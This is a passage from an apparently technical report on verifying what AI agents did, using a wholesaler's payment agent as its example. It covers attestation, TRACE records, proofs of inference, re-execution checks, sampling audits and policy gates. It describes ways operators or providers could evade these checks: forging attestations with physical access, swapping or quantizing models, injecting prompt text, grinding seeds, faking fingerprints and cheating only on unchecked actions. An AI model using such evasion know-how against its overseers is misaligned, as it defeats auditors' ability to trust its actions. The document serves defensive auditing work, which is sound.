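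Attestation can also control which programs receive a secret. In NVIDIA's description, the owner of an encrypted model releases the decryption key only after the virtual machine has passed attestation. The wholesaler could do the same with the key that signs its payment orders. If attestation covers only individual orders, an operator could run the approved gate for the orders it shows the auditor and send others from a second program without a gate. The second program could not pay anyone if the approved program held the only key the bank accepts and never released it.

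*Who Governs the Machine?* describes the Trusted Agent Platform, a proposal for agents that work together. It places several agents in one confidential virtual machine and combines their measurements into a single attested identity. The wholesaler's agent and the sub-agent that sends orders to the bank could then share one attestation.

### TRACE, a common format for attested records

Attestation formats differ by vendor, so an auditor needs different tools to read one from AMD and one from NVIDIA. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for putting such evidence into one signed record. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, introduced it in June 2026. In August, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would take over governance. The Coalition for Secure AI will host the technical work.

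The Linux Foundation lists AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) as developers, but TII (2026) describes Microsoft only as a supporter. Moving the project to a foundation prevents a single company from controlling the format but does not change who holds the hardware keys. AMD and Intel also make the processors on which many of the records depend.

The project page, *TRACE v0.1* (2026), includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments:

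| Part of the record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Agent | The agent's name |
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights |
| Machine | The type of TEE and the measurement |
| Policy | A hash of the rules, their version and whether the system enforced them |
| Data | A label, here "confidential" |
| Tool calls | One hash of the whole transcript and the number of calls, here three |
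| Build | The service that built the software and a hash of the result |
| Appraisal | A named verifier's verdict on the evidence |
| Log | A link to an entry in a public transparency log |

For the wholesaler, such a record would tie the payment rule, the program and the tool calls to one attested machine. The auditor could check the record without contacting the issuer. But to see that the agent had paid 4,800 euros to supplier 17, she would have to get the transcript from the operator, because the record contains only a hash of it.

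*Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Aaron Fulkerson, OPAQUE's chief executive, believes people can use TRACE to prove what agents "actually did". The sample record supports a narrower claim, that the attested software recorded three tool calls. If the agent made a fourth call by another route, the record would still show three.

Some fields also depend on information from people. The hardware can sign the label "confidential", but it cannot check whether someone chose the right label for the wholesaler's invoices. The sample record lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model and includes a hash of its weights. An operator that uses a closed model over the internet does not have the weights to hash, so it would have to copy a value from the provider or obtain the provider's own attestation.

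Mboizi (2026) lists further limits in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*. A TRACE record does not prove that the model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful, and does not include the model's internal reasoning. TRACE also does not protect the TEE against *side-channel attacks*, which infer secrets from side effects of a computation.

Version 0.1 is a preview that may change in ways that break existing software. Its reference library had nearly 135,000 downloads in the first ten weeks. That suggests interest, but automated systems also download such libraries, so the count is a poor measure of how many agents produce these records.

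### When the operator owns the machine

Researchers with physical access to a machine have defeated such hardware's protection, and chip vendors do not cover this case. In a security bulletin of October 2025, AMD classed physical attacks as out of scope for its TEE technology and said it planned no fix. *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that Intel confirmed the same exclusion. AMD did release updates for a different flaw that required physical access, but its notice, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, also puts that flaw outside the guarantee.

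The security specialist Bruce Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that these enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access. Whether the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks matters depends on who owns the machine. If the operator rents a server from a large cloud provider, the remaining risk is fairly small. The operator's staff can't enter the data centre. The provider's staff can, but the provider gains nothing from hiding a customer's bad payment and would lose a lot of business if caught.

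If the operator owns the server, the company that might owe the wholesaler money has unsupervised physical access to the machine for as long as it likes. The auditor wanted attestation because she did not trust the operator, but the vendor's guarantee does not cover what the operator could do with that access. If the operator obtained the machine's attestation key, it could sign a false statement that the approved gate had run, and all the auditor's comparisons would succeed.

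Protecting the GPU does not remove this weakness. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promotes the technology for models that run on a customer's premises. But the GPU relies on a TEE from Intel or AMD, and both companies exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

The auditor therefore needs to know where the machine is. An attestation from AWS's Nitro Enclaves leads back to AWS's own certificate, so she at least knows that AWS ran the hardware. A signature from an Intel or AMD processor shows that the chip is genuine but doesn't by itself show whose building it is in. To find that out, she needs a statement from the data centre or an inspection, and she has to trust whoever provides it.

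Attestation on the operator's own server is still useful. It can expose an employee who changes the gate remotely or an outside hacker who replaces it, since neither has physical access to the machine. It can also reveal an honest mistake, such as an old version of the gate restored from a backup. Against the owner, it mainly makes cheating harder. Few companies would go to that trouble over a single payment of 4,800 euros, but an operator that obtained the key once could use it to cover up any number of payments until the chip vendor found out and revoked it.

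## Whether the model's output was computed as claimed

Attestation can show that the approved gate and the declared agent software handled the invoice, but the agent's language model often runs on another company's server. That server receives the invoice and the agent's instructions and returns the text of an order for 4,800 euros. The auditor doesn't know which model wrote the text, or whether someone changed it before it reached the agent.

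*Computational integrity* is the claim that a particular model, given a particular input, produced a particular output. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

$$y = F(W, x, r)$$

where $W$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for everything the model read and $y$ for its answer. The *seed* $r$ is a random number that settles the choice when several next words are plausible. The provider, the company that runs the model, publishes a commitment to $W$ in advance. Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words and have nothing to do with the access tokens in OAuth.

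The claim is about how the output was computed, so, as Basu objects, it can be true even when the output is a hallucination. Proving it still helps an auditor, because the proof rules out a swapped model or a tampered reply as the cause of a mistake.

A provider can cheat on any of the four parts, and Solberg's design has a defence for each:

- The weights: a provider that supplies its own commitment could commit to a cheaper model. The auditor should get the commitment from a public registry, and for an open-weight model she can recompute it.
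- The input: the provider could insert "approve every invoice from supplier 31" before the wholesaler's instructions. A proof for that longer prompt would be valid, so she needs to see the complete prompt.
- The seed: the provider could try seeds until the model gives the answer it wants. Solberg computes the seed from a random number that the client chooses. The provider can still refuse to answer until it gets a number it likes, so clients should count refusals.
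- The answer: the model might write "pay 4,800 euros, but first confirm the new account by telephone", and the provider might pass on only the first three words. Solberg's proof covers the rule for when an answer ends, so the shortened answer fails.

The auditor also has to compare $y$ with the order the bank received, since the agent's software could have changed it on the way.

### Model substitution

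A provider saves money if it answers with a smaller model than the one it sells. It can also *quantize* the model, storing each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the weights to a quarter but can make the answers worse. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also considers a routing service that swaps models to cut costs and an attacker who tampers with the reply. It warns that users can't reliably identify a model from its answers.

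Customers receive different quality under the same model name. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites tests of companies that serve the open-weight model Kimi K2. Some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to the reference version, by a rough measure of how the model called tools. This doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because a wrong setting could have the same effect. For weeks, a bug at Anthropic kept its models from choosing the most likely tokens, and some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. Honest providers therefore have their own reasons to want checks on whether output was computed correctly.

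### How a proof of inference works

Running a trained model is called *inference*. Proving that an inference was done correctly requires an exact definition of the computation. Models normally run on floating-point numbers, which the chip rounds after each step, so the result depends on the order of the additions. With rounding to three significant digits, $(1000 + 4) + 4$ gives 1000, but $1000 + (4 + 4)$ gives 1010. Proof systems need one correct result, so their designers usually replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules.

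The whole-number version is a slightly different model. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, has the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. Converting two later Qwen models to whole numbers lowered their scores on two standard benchmarks by at most 1.7 percentage points. A proof covers only the whole-number version, so the provider has to use that version to answer customers.

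The prover then writes the calculation as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime $p$. Numbers that differ by a multiple of $p$ count as equal in these equations, so if $p$ were 101, a prover could pass off 132 as 31. Solberg's $p$ is about $2^{31}$, and the system's extra checks keep both sides of every equation small enough to prevent this.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three building blocks that recur in these proofs. A commitment fixes the weights and many of the intermediate results. *Sumcheck* is used for matrix multiplication, and *lookup tables* are used for steps that are awkward to write as sums and products.

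Every entry in a matrix product is a sum of products. Suppose the inputs are (1, 2, 3, 5), the weights are (1, 2, 2, 4), and the prover claims that

$$1\cdot1 + 2\cdot2 + 3\cdot2 + 5\cdot4 = 31 .$$

An auditor could add this up herself, but a model computes a huge number of much longer sums. With sumcheck, she asks a few random questions about each sum instead of doing the long addition.

1. Both sides label the four positions (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and turn each list into a formula that gives the right number at each label. For the inputs this is $A(X,Y) = 1 + 2X + Y + XY$, and for the weights $B(X,Y) = 1 + X + Y + XY$.
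2. The prover adds up the products over $Y$ only and sends the result, $g_1(X) = 5 + 13X + 8X^2$. The verifier checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = 5 + 26 = 31$.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 2, and computes $g_1(2) = 63$. The prover now has to show that $A(2,0)B(2,0) + A(2,1)B(2,1) = 63$, which is a sum of two terms instead of four.
4. The prover sends $g_2(Y) = A(2,Y)B(2,Y) = 15 + 24Y + 9Y^2$. The verifier checks that $g_2(0) + g_2(1) = 15 + 48 = 63$, picks another random number, say 3, and computes $g_2(3) = 168$.
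5. The prover uses the commitments to show that $A(2,3) = 14$ and $B(2,3) = 12$. Since $14 \cdot 12 = 168$, the verifier accepts.

If the prover claims 32 instead, it has to send a different formula in step 2, such as $6 + 13X + 7X^2$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 32. At $X = 2$ this gives 60, so the prover has to defend 60 as the value of a sum that is really 63. The true and false formulas agree only at $X = 1$ and $X = -1$, and two different quadratic formulas can agree at no more than two points. Solberg's verifier draws its random numbers from about $2^{124}$ possibilities, so the chance of drawing a point where the formulas agree is negligible in practice.

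Each round of sumcheck halves the number of terms in the sum. The longest sums in the model's linear layers have $2^{15}$, or 32,768, terms and need 15 rounds. A false result for one of these sums passes sumcheck with probability at most $15 \cdot 2 / 2^{124}$, or about $2^{-119}$. Solberg puts the error bound for the whole interactive proof at $2^{-103}$.

A lookup table works for functions such as the exponential. Both sides fix a table of valid input–output pairs in advance, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. Suppose it used pair $u$ twice and pair $v$ once, with each pair encoded as one number. For a random $Z$, the verifier checks that

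$$\frac{1}{Z-u} + \frac{1}{Z-u} + \frac{1}{Z-v} = \frac{2}{Z-u} + \frac{1}{Z-v} .$$

The left side has one fraction for each use, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times the prover used that entry. If the prover had used a pair outside the table, nothing on the right would match its fraction, and the two sides would differ for almost every $Z$. Working modulo $p$ creates another loophole, because $p$ copies of the same false fraction add up to zero. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of fewer than $p$.

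The prover links these steps from the answer back through the model's layers to the prompt. No verifier has to be online to ask the questions, because the prover computes each question's "random" number by hashing everything it has sent so far. If the prover changes an earlier message to suit a later question, that question changes too. The auditor can check the proof months later.

Some of these proofs are not zero-knowledge. Anthropic's system, FlashProve, hides the weights, but Solberg's doesn't. Anyone who collected about 19,000 proofs from Solberg's system could reconstruct the whole model, which would take a customer about 16 months at 40 proofs a day. Solberg therefore recommends the current system only for models whose weights are already public.

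### Why proving costs more than running

Xia and colleagues attribute the extra computation to the size of the numbers that proofs use and the amount of data they cover. AI chips are fastest at multiplying numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while proof systems work with numbers of 31 to 256 bits and until recently left the chips' fastest circuits unused. A model can discard most intermediate results as soon as it has used them, but a prover has to account for all of them. For 4,096 tokens, Solberg's prover makes about 108 billion lookups and commits to 117 billion numbers, of which only 34 billion are weights.

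The prover has to encode and hash all these numbers, which don't fit in a GPU's memory at once, so it works through the model layer by layer and recomputes data it has no room to store. But the provider can commit to the weights once and reuse that commitment for many proofs.

A chip that speeds up only one step would have a limited effect, because the slowest step varies with the proof system and the length of the prompt. When Xia and colleagues measured zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, the slowest step for a prompt of 1,024 tokens was opening commitments, which took 36% of the time. For 2,048 tokens, it was recomputing the model in the proof's own arithmetic, which took 44%. In other systems, sumcheck or the commitments themselves took the largest share.

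The extra time needed for proofs fell quickly during 2026. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models. In November, Solberg reported that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference for Qwen2.5-32B. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as long as the inference for a model with 400 billion parameters. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve averages about 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens.

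### Reported proving times

The survey by Xia and colleagues collects speeds published up to November 2026. It includes DeepProve, which Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) present as the first efficient proof system for a complete generated answer. The table below adds FlashProve and Solberg's Sable, and converts each speed into the time for 2,000 tokens.

| System | Published | Model (parameters) | Hardware | Reported speed | Time for 2,000 tokens |
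|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | LLaMA-2 (13 billion) | One A100 GPU | 803 s for a pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 min |
| DeepProve | May 2026 | GPT-2 (124 million) | CPU server | 174 tokens/min | 11.5 min |
| DeepProve | May 2026 | Gemma 3 (270 million) | CPU server | 86 tokens/min | 23 min |
| zkAgent | By November 2026 | GPT-2 (124 million) | CPU server | 0.30 s per token | 10 min |
| Attestable | August 2026 | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | One H100 GPU | 53 tokens/s | 38 s |
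| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | One H100 GPU | 110 tokens/s | 18 s |
| Sable | November 2026 | Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 45 s |

The last column puts the rates on one scale and is not a prediction of how long a customer would wait. GPT-2, for example, can handle only 1,024 tokens at a time. Short texts also take longer to prove per token. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), DeepProve's software took 104 seconds to prove GPT-2's computation on 16 tokens, or 6.5 seconds per token. That is about 19 times as long as at DeepProve's best rate, though on a different machine.

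zkLLM can prove the model's pass over a finished 2,000-token answer in about 13 minutes. One pass can check the whole answer because each token depends only on the text before it. The weights don't change between tokens, so they need only one commitment, which took 986 seconds. Karvonen and colleagues repeat a much higher estimate of 18 days for proving and 23 days for commitments, which assumes a separate proof and a new commitment for every token. However, zkLLM doesn't prove the choice of each token, and Gailly and colleagues count it among the systems that cover only parts of an inference.

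FlashProve takes 223 seconds to prove a batch of 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each. But Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that by default each proof checks only the one token that follows the 1,024. If the order reads "pay 4,800 euros to supplier 17", a default proof might establish only that the model wrote "17". An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than whether the model would have chosen that token.

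FlashProve has unusually strong evidence for its soundness. Anthropic and its academic partners proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone still has to check that they do.

Attestable, a start-up, has published much less. It announced in August that practical zero-knowledge proofs had been "considered impossible" and that it had solved the problem. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* checked the company's publications on 12 August and found that they did not name the proof system, included no soundness analysis and provided nothing outsiders could run. In November, Xia and colleagues still had only the company's blog post to cite. Attestable reports that verification takes less than a second,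 but without knowing the proof system, outsiders cannot judge whether a false answer would pass.

Solberg's figures are the easiest to apply to the wholesaler, because a Sable proof covers the complete answer. Suppose the instructions and the invoice come to 2,096 tokens and the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before the order. The proof then takes about 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 US cents at public GPU prices. The auditor downloads 135 mebibytes and needs 19 seconds to check them on one processor core. Solberg's own software takes about 75 seconds to write 2,000 tokens for a single customer, so the proof roughly doubles the wait. The provider's costs rise by a larger factor, because a server normally answers many customers at once.

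A payment may also involve dozens of model calls, for instance to read the invoice, look up the supplier and match the delivery note. A proof of the last call does not verify the others. If a different model summarised the invoice in an earlier call, the declared model might compute the payment order correctly from a wrong summary.

### Running the model again

An auditor who has the weights can run the model on the same input and compare the answers, but numerical noise can make them differ even when the provider ran the model as claimed. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same question over 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the most likely token. The provider and auditor can get identical results if they use the same type of chip and suitably designed software, but providers use many types of chip.

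Their method, Token-DiFR, removes most of the remaining variation by having both sides use the same seed. The model gives each possible token $i$ a score $\ell_i$. The software adds random noise $g_i$, multiplied by a setting $T$ called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. The same seed produces the same noise, so only small numerical differences in $\ell_i$ remain. If the provider reports token $t^*$ and the auditor's run picks $\hat t$, the difference is

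$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}) .$$

It is zero when the tokens match and small when numerical noise has changed the choice between two closely scored tokens. It is large if the provider has changed "4,800" to "5,800" and the model scored the 4 well above the 5.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the experiments. Averaging $\delta$ over 300 tokens distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the full version almost without error. Smaller changes were harder to detect. For one model, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was difficult to detect when the provider and auditor used different GPUs.

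The provider's only extra work is using an agreed seed. The auditor's run takes less computing time than the original because she can feed in the whole answer at once instead of generating it token by token.

This is statistical evidence, so it is weaker than a proof. It works well for detecting a provider that uses the wrong model all month. A single payment is harder to check because the decision may come down to one token. If the model was almost undecided between "approve" and "hold", a dishonest provider can switch the two, and the small $\delta$ looks like noise. Karvonen and colleagues accept that single tokens usually carry too little information for a reliable verdict. The auditor also needs the weights, so for a closed model she depends on the company that owns it.

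In a related approach, the provider sends *fingerprints*, short summaries of the model's intermediate results. Karvonen and colleagues needed the fingerprints of only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. But fingerprints don't show that the model generated the text. The provider could write "pay 4,800 euros to supplier 71" itself, run the declared model over that sentence and send the resulting fingerprints, which would match the auditor's calculation.

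### Checking random parts of the calculation

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that falls between rerunning the model and proving every step. A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the values of units in the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function $\phi$.

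1. The provider runs the model and commits to the values of all units with a Merkle tree. The correct weights are also under a commitment.
2. The auditor picks a random unit $j$ in the last layer. The provider opens the value $a_j$, the values $a_i$ that feed into it and the weights $w_{ij}$.
3. She checks that $a_j = \phi\big(\sum_i w_{ij} a_i\big)$.
4. She picks one of the units that fed into $j$ at random and repeats the check, until she reaches the input.

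The verifier follows a path back to the input because separate random checks would miss too much. In the experiments, two models often differed noticeably only in their later layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass even for the wrong model. The path also ends at the invoice, which the provider can't change.

The provider has to open only a few values rather than prove every equation, so producing the evidence takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but the guarantee is narrower. Anchuri and colleagues call it *other-model soundness*, meaning that the check detects a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the declared one. The guarantee does not cover a quantized version that nearly always gives the same answers.

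They also tried to cheat while using the right model, for instance by swapping the scores of two possible outputs or searching for false intermediate values that fit the weights. The check caught these attempts on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B. Nobody has proved that a better attack would fail, so this evidence is weaker than the mathematical bounds for sumcheck. The check also reveals some of the model's weights.

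*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* describes another approach that requires little extra computation. It starts with methods that let a provider run a model without seeing the customer's text, then adds a few extra tokens to the calculation to allow some forms of verification. This mainly suits customers who already use such privacy methods.

### Two providers and a referee

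The wholesaler could also send the invoice to two providers that run the same model. If both return the same order, the wholesaler accepts it. If one returns 4,800 euros and the other 5,800, the providers have to find the first step where their calculations differ.

Anchuri and colleagues describe a procedure for this, based on earlier work on outsourced computing. Both providers commit to their intermediate results, and a referee compares the results halfway through. If the results match, the difference lies in the second half. Otherwise, it lies in the first. The referee keeps halving the range until one step is left, then recalculates only that step, so it doesn't need to be able to run the model. For a calculation with a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds.

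The procedure identifies the right answer if at least one of the two providers is honest. If both return the same false order, the referee never starts. The wholesaler also pays for two runs. Both providers need software that gives identical results, or numerical noise will trigger disputes.

*VeriLLM* (2025) checks a model's output without repeating the whole computation. The provider commits to the model's intermediate results in a Merkle tree and publishes its root on a blockchain. An unpredictable but checkable random function then selects positions, and verifiers recompute only those. A single honest verifier can prove that a value is wrong, with a zero-knowledge proof as the last resort in a dispute. However, the method still needs at least one honest verifier, and nobody may bother to check a routine payment of 4,800 euros.

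### How many actions to check

An auditor can reduce the cost of any of these methods by checking only some actions. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the agent's actions used the wrong model, and she checks $n$ actions at random. If $n$ is small compared with the total, the probability of finding at least one bad action is

$$1 - (1-f)^n .$$

To reach 95%, she needs $(1-f)^n \le 0.05$, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} .$$

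For $f = 1\%$, the smallest such number is 299, and it is nearly the same whether the agent took ten thousand actions or ten million. A large volume of requests therefore doesn't help a provider hide that it uses a cheaper model for one request in a hundred.

The formula assumes that a check detects every bad action. If it detects only half of them, she has to replace $f$ with $f/2$ and check 598 actions. A check that wrongly flags 1% of honest actions will flag about three in a sample of 299, so she needs a second, stricter test before accusing anyone.

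Random checks are much less likely to catch a single bad action. If one of $N$ actions is bad and she checks $n$ different ones, she finds it with probability $n/N$. With 10,000 actions, she has to check 9,500 to reach 95%. The wholesaler's agent made 212 payments in March, and she would have to check 202 of them to find a single false one with 95% probability, so sampling saves little work over checking them all.

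The provider also must not know which actions she will check, or it could use the right model for those and the cheap one for the rest. It therefore has to commit to every input, seed and output before she chooses, and store the data until then. She can choose only from actions she knows about, so an incomplete log weakens the sample.

Penalties can make up for a small sample. If she checks 299 of 10,000 actions, a single false payment has a 3% chance of being among them. A provider that gains 1,000 euros from it loses money on average only if the penalty is more than about 33,000 euros. A penalty of that size may be realistic for a large company with a contract to lose, but not for a small one that can go bankrupt.

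Sampling is therefore most useful when an agent takes many actions that are each worth little. If each action needs one model call of 4,096 tokens, 299 proofs would cost about 19 dollars at Solberg's prices and keep one GPU busy for just under eight hours. Proving all 212 payments in March would cost about 14 dollars. For payments of several thousand euros, the wholesaler has little reason to prove only a sample, as long as it can use an open-weight model of this size.

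## Whether the action obeyed a stated rule

Suppose the auditor has a valid proof that the declared model, given the invoice, produced an order for 5,200 euros to supplier 17. The provider ran the declared model as promised, but the order breaks the wholesaler's rule.

A *policy* is a written rule, precise enough for a machine to apply, about which actions an agent may take. An action $a$ *complies* with a policy $P$ in a context $c$ if

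$$P(a, c) = 1 .$$

This simplifies a definition from *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026), which treats a policy as a deterministic function, so the same inputs always give the same answer. For the wholesaler, $a$ is "480,000 cents to supplier 17". If the wholesaler adds a monthly budget of 20,000 euros, $c$ has to include the month's total so far, so the same order may comply on 3 March but not on 28 March.

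The formula does not include the model's weights, so the check would be the same whether a language model, a clerk or a random process chose the amount and the payee. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) points out that institutions have long worked this way. A prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, but nobody has to understand the doctor's reasoning. However, a policy can use only facts that somebody can state exactly, so a fixed program cannot apply a rule such as "pay only reasonable invoices".

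There are two ways to give an outside auditor evidence of compliance. In the first, a gate applies the policy and passes or stops the order. The auditor then relies on the gate's program and on whoever runs it, so she needs an attestation, or a record from which she can repeat the decision. In the second, the agent's side sends the order with a *compliance certificate*, which is a proof that this action satisfies this policy. Anyone with the right public key can check the certificate without knowing which machine produced it. But a certificate alone doesn't stop a payment, so the bank needs its own gate to refuse orders that arrive without one, though this gate can be simple because it only checks proofs.

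### The payment at a gate

In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, the agent decides what to propose and collects the evidence, but only the gate can authorise the payment.

1. The agent proposes to pay supplier 17's invoice. The gate returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the facts it needs.
2. The agent asks for these facts. The accounts system states the payee, the amount and that the invoice is unpaid, and the warehouse system states how many cartons a clerk counted. Each system signs its answer together with its own name, the request's identifier and an expiry time.
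3. The gate checks each signature against a key registered in advance. It also checks that the identifiers match, that no answer has expired and that none is missing.
4. The gate applies the policy to the signed values. It refuses anything the policy does not explicitly permit.
5. If the policy permits the payment, the gate sends the order to the bank, or gives the agent a signed token that is valid only for this order. It then signs a receipt and adds the decision to a tamper-evident log.

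In Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language, the rule could look like this:

```
permit(
  principal,
  action == Action::"pay_invoice",
  resource
) when {
  context.amount_cents <= 500000 &&
  [12, 17, 31].contains(context.payee) &&
  context.invoice_open == true &&
  context.cartons_counted == context.cartons_billed
};
```

The agent carries the evidence but cannot forge it, because it has none of the signing keys. It also cannot reuse last month's delivery count, because that answer contains a different identifier. An auditor can later check the signatures, run the policy on the recorded values and see whether she gets the same decision.

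A policy can also require a receipt for one action before it allows another. In Salfeld-Nebgen's medical example, a doctor's agent can prescribe for a transferred patient only with a receipt showing that the previous hospital released the records. The wholesaler's policy could likewise allow a payment to a new bank account only with a receipt showing that an employee had confirmed the change with the supplier by telephone.

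The oracle problem remains, because the gate checks only that the warehouse system signed the count, not whether the count is correct. A fact can also change between the signature and the payment, so the expiry time has to be short for facts that change quickly. Collecting several signed answers takes time and engineering work, which Salfeld-Nebgen considers proportionate for high-stakes actions but possibly not for routine ones. The company also has to decide which actions need the gate.

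### Proving that the gate's code is correct

The faulty gate described earlier compares amounts as text. If the auditor tests it with 5,200 euros, it correctly refuses, because "5200" sorts after "5000", but it would still let 10,000 euros through. *Formal verification* replaces such spot checks with a computer-checked proof that the program gives the specified answer for every possible input.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote a gate in Lean, the proof language that Anthropic used for FlashProve. They proved that the gate allows an action exactly when

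$$(\text{some permission applies}) \land (\text{every requirement holds}) \land (\text{no prohibition applies}) \land (\text{no error occurred}).$$

The last condition matters when data is missing. Suppose a rule forbids payments to suppliers on a blocklist, and the list fails to load. A carelessly written program might treat the list as empty and allow the payment, but LEANGUARD treats missing data as an error and blocks the payment.

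Its rules can also refer to earlier events, such as a clerk counting the delivery before the payment. The gate records each order before sending it, so if the bank's reply gets lost, the agent can't pay the same invoice again while the result of the first attempt is unknown. Lean checks the proofs once, when the developer builds the policy, so checking them doesn't slow down individual payments.

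A proof may cover a model of the gate rather than the program that runs. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how Cedar's developers wrote a readable version of the system in Lean and proved its main properties. The production code is in Rust, so they fed both versions the same random inputs and compared the answers. The proofs and the comparison both uncovered subtle bugs before release. The comparison is only a test, so differences that no random input triggered could remain.

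A correct gate also doesn't help if somebody has mistranslated the written policy into code. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to translate customer-service policies into rules, then checked the rules automatically for structural faults. They had to repair or reject 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. One draft required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the tools that authenticate customers, so no conversation could have started.

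Another faulty rule passed the structural checks. The policy for a telephone company required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The translated rule instead banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time an agent should send one, and a formally verified gate would have enforced that ban perfectly. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying recorded conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs.

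### Compliance certificates

Producing a certificate requires turning the policy into equations that a proof system can handle. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) does this by giving each statement a number, where zero means true and any positive number means false.

| Statement | Number |
|---|---|
| $s = t$ | $(s - t)^2$ |
| $A$ and $B$ | $A + B$ |
| $A$ or $B$ | $A \cdot B$ |
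| $s < t$ | 0 if it holds, otherwise 1 |

The wholesaler's list of suppliers says that the payee is 12 or 17 or 31. For payee $x$, this becomes

$$(x-12)^2\,(x-17)^2\,(x-31)^2 .$$

For supplier 17, the result is $25 \cdot 0 \cdot 196 = 0$, so paying it obeys the rule. For supplier 18, the result is $36 \cdot 1 \cdot 169 = 6{,}084$, so paying it breaks the rule. The size of a positive result has no meaning. Supplier 71 gives more than 16 billion, but paying it is no more forbidden than paying supplier 18.

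The limit of 5,000 euros adds a second term, which is 0 if the amount is at most 500,000 cents and 1 otherwise. An order to supplier 17 for 4,800 euros gives $0 + 0 = 0$ and complies, while one for 5,200 euros gives $0 + 1 = 1$ and violates the rule.

The squares prevent errors from cancelling out. Suppose a policy requires two numbers in the order to match two numbers in the invoice, and one is too high by 1 while the other is too low by 1. The squared errors add up to $1^2 + (-1)^2 = 2$, so the order fails. Without the squares, the sum would be $1 + (-1) = 0$ and the order would pass.

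This argument works for ordinary whole numbers, but many proof systems calculate modulo a prime. Modulo 5, for example, $1^2 + 2^2$ equals 0, so two false statements would combine into a true one. A practical system therefore has to check the terms separately or use a proof system for ordinary integers, such as Zinc, which Gabbay suggests.

Policies can also involve longer calculations. Gabbay shows this with a table of powers, where the entry for $2^2 = 4$ points to the entry for $2^1 = 2$, which points to $2^0 = 1$. The equations check each step and each pointer. A monthly budget could work the same way, with each payment's entry pointing to the previous total.

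The finished certificate has six parts:

| Part | For the 4,800 euros |
|---|---|
| Policy identifier | The payment rule and the version of the program that translated it into equations |
| Action | Pay 480,000 cents to supplier 17 |
| Public data | Whatever else the bank needs for the check |
| Verification key | The key for checking proofs about this policy |
| Hash of the parameters | The approved settings of the proof system |
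| Proof | Evidence that private data exists for which the equations give zero |

The bank hardly needs a certificate for a rule this simple, because it can see the amount and the payee in the order and could apply the rule itself. A certificate is more useful if the wholesaler wants to keep part of the rule or its data private. The certificate could prove that the payee is on the wholesaler's list of suppliers without showing the list, or that the month's payments are within budget without revealing the total. The wholesaler would first have to commit to the list; otherwise, the operator could make the proof with a list of its own.

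The certificate shows only that the action satisfies the equations. According to Gabbay, it does not show that the translating program is free of bugs or that the policy is wise. Gabbay presents the mathematics and a plan, and leaves to future work the question of what resources are needed to produce such proofs.

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) use ordinary logical proofs instead of cryptographic ones. The agent attaches a Lean proof to each tool call, and a program called the Airlock makes the call only if the proof is correct. They contrast this with a gate that has to work out for itself whether a call obeys the rules, and can therefore enforce only rules simple enough to check on the spot. The Airlock only has to check a proof, which is usually much easier than finding one.

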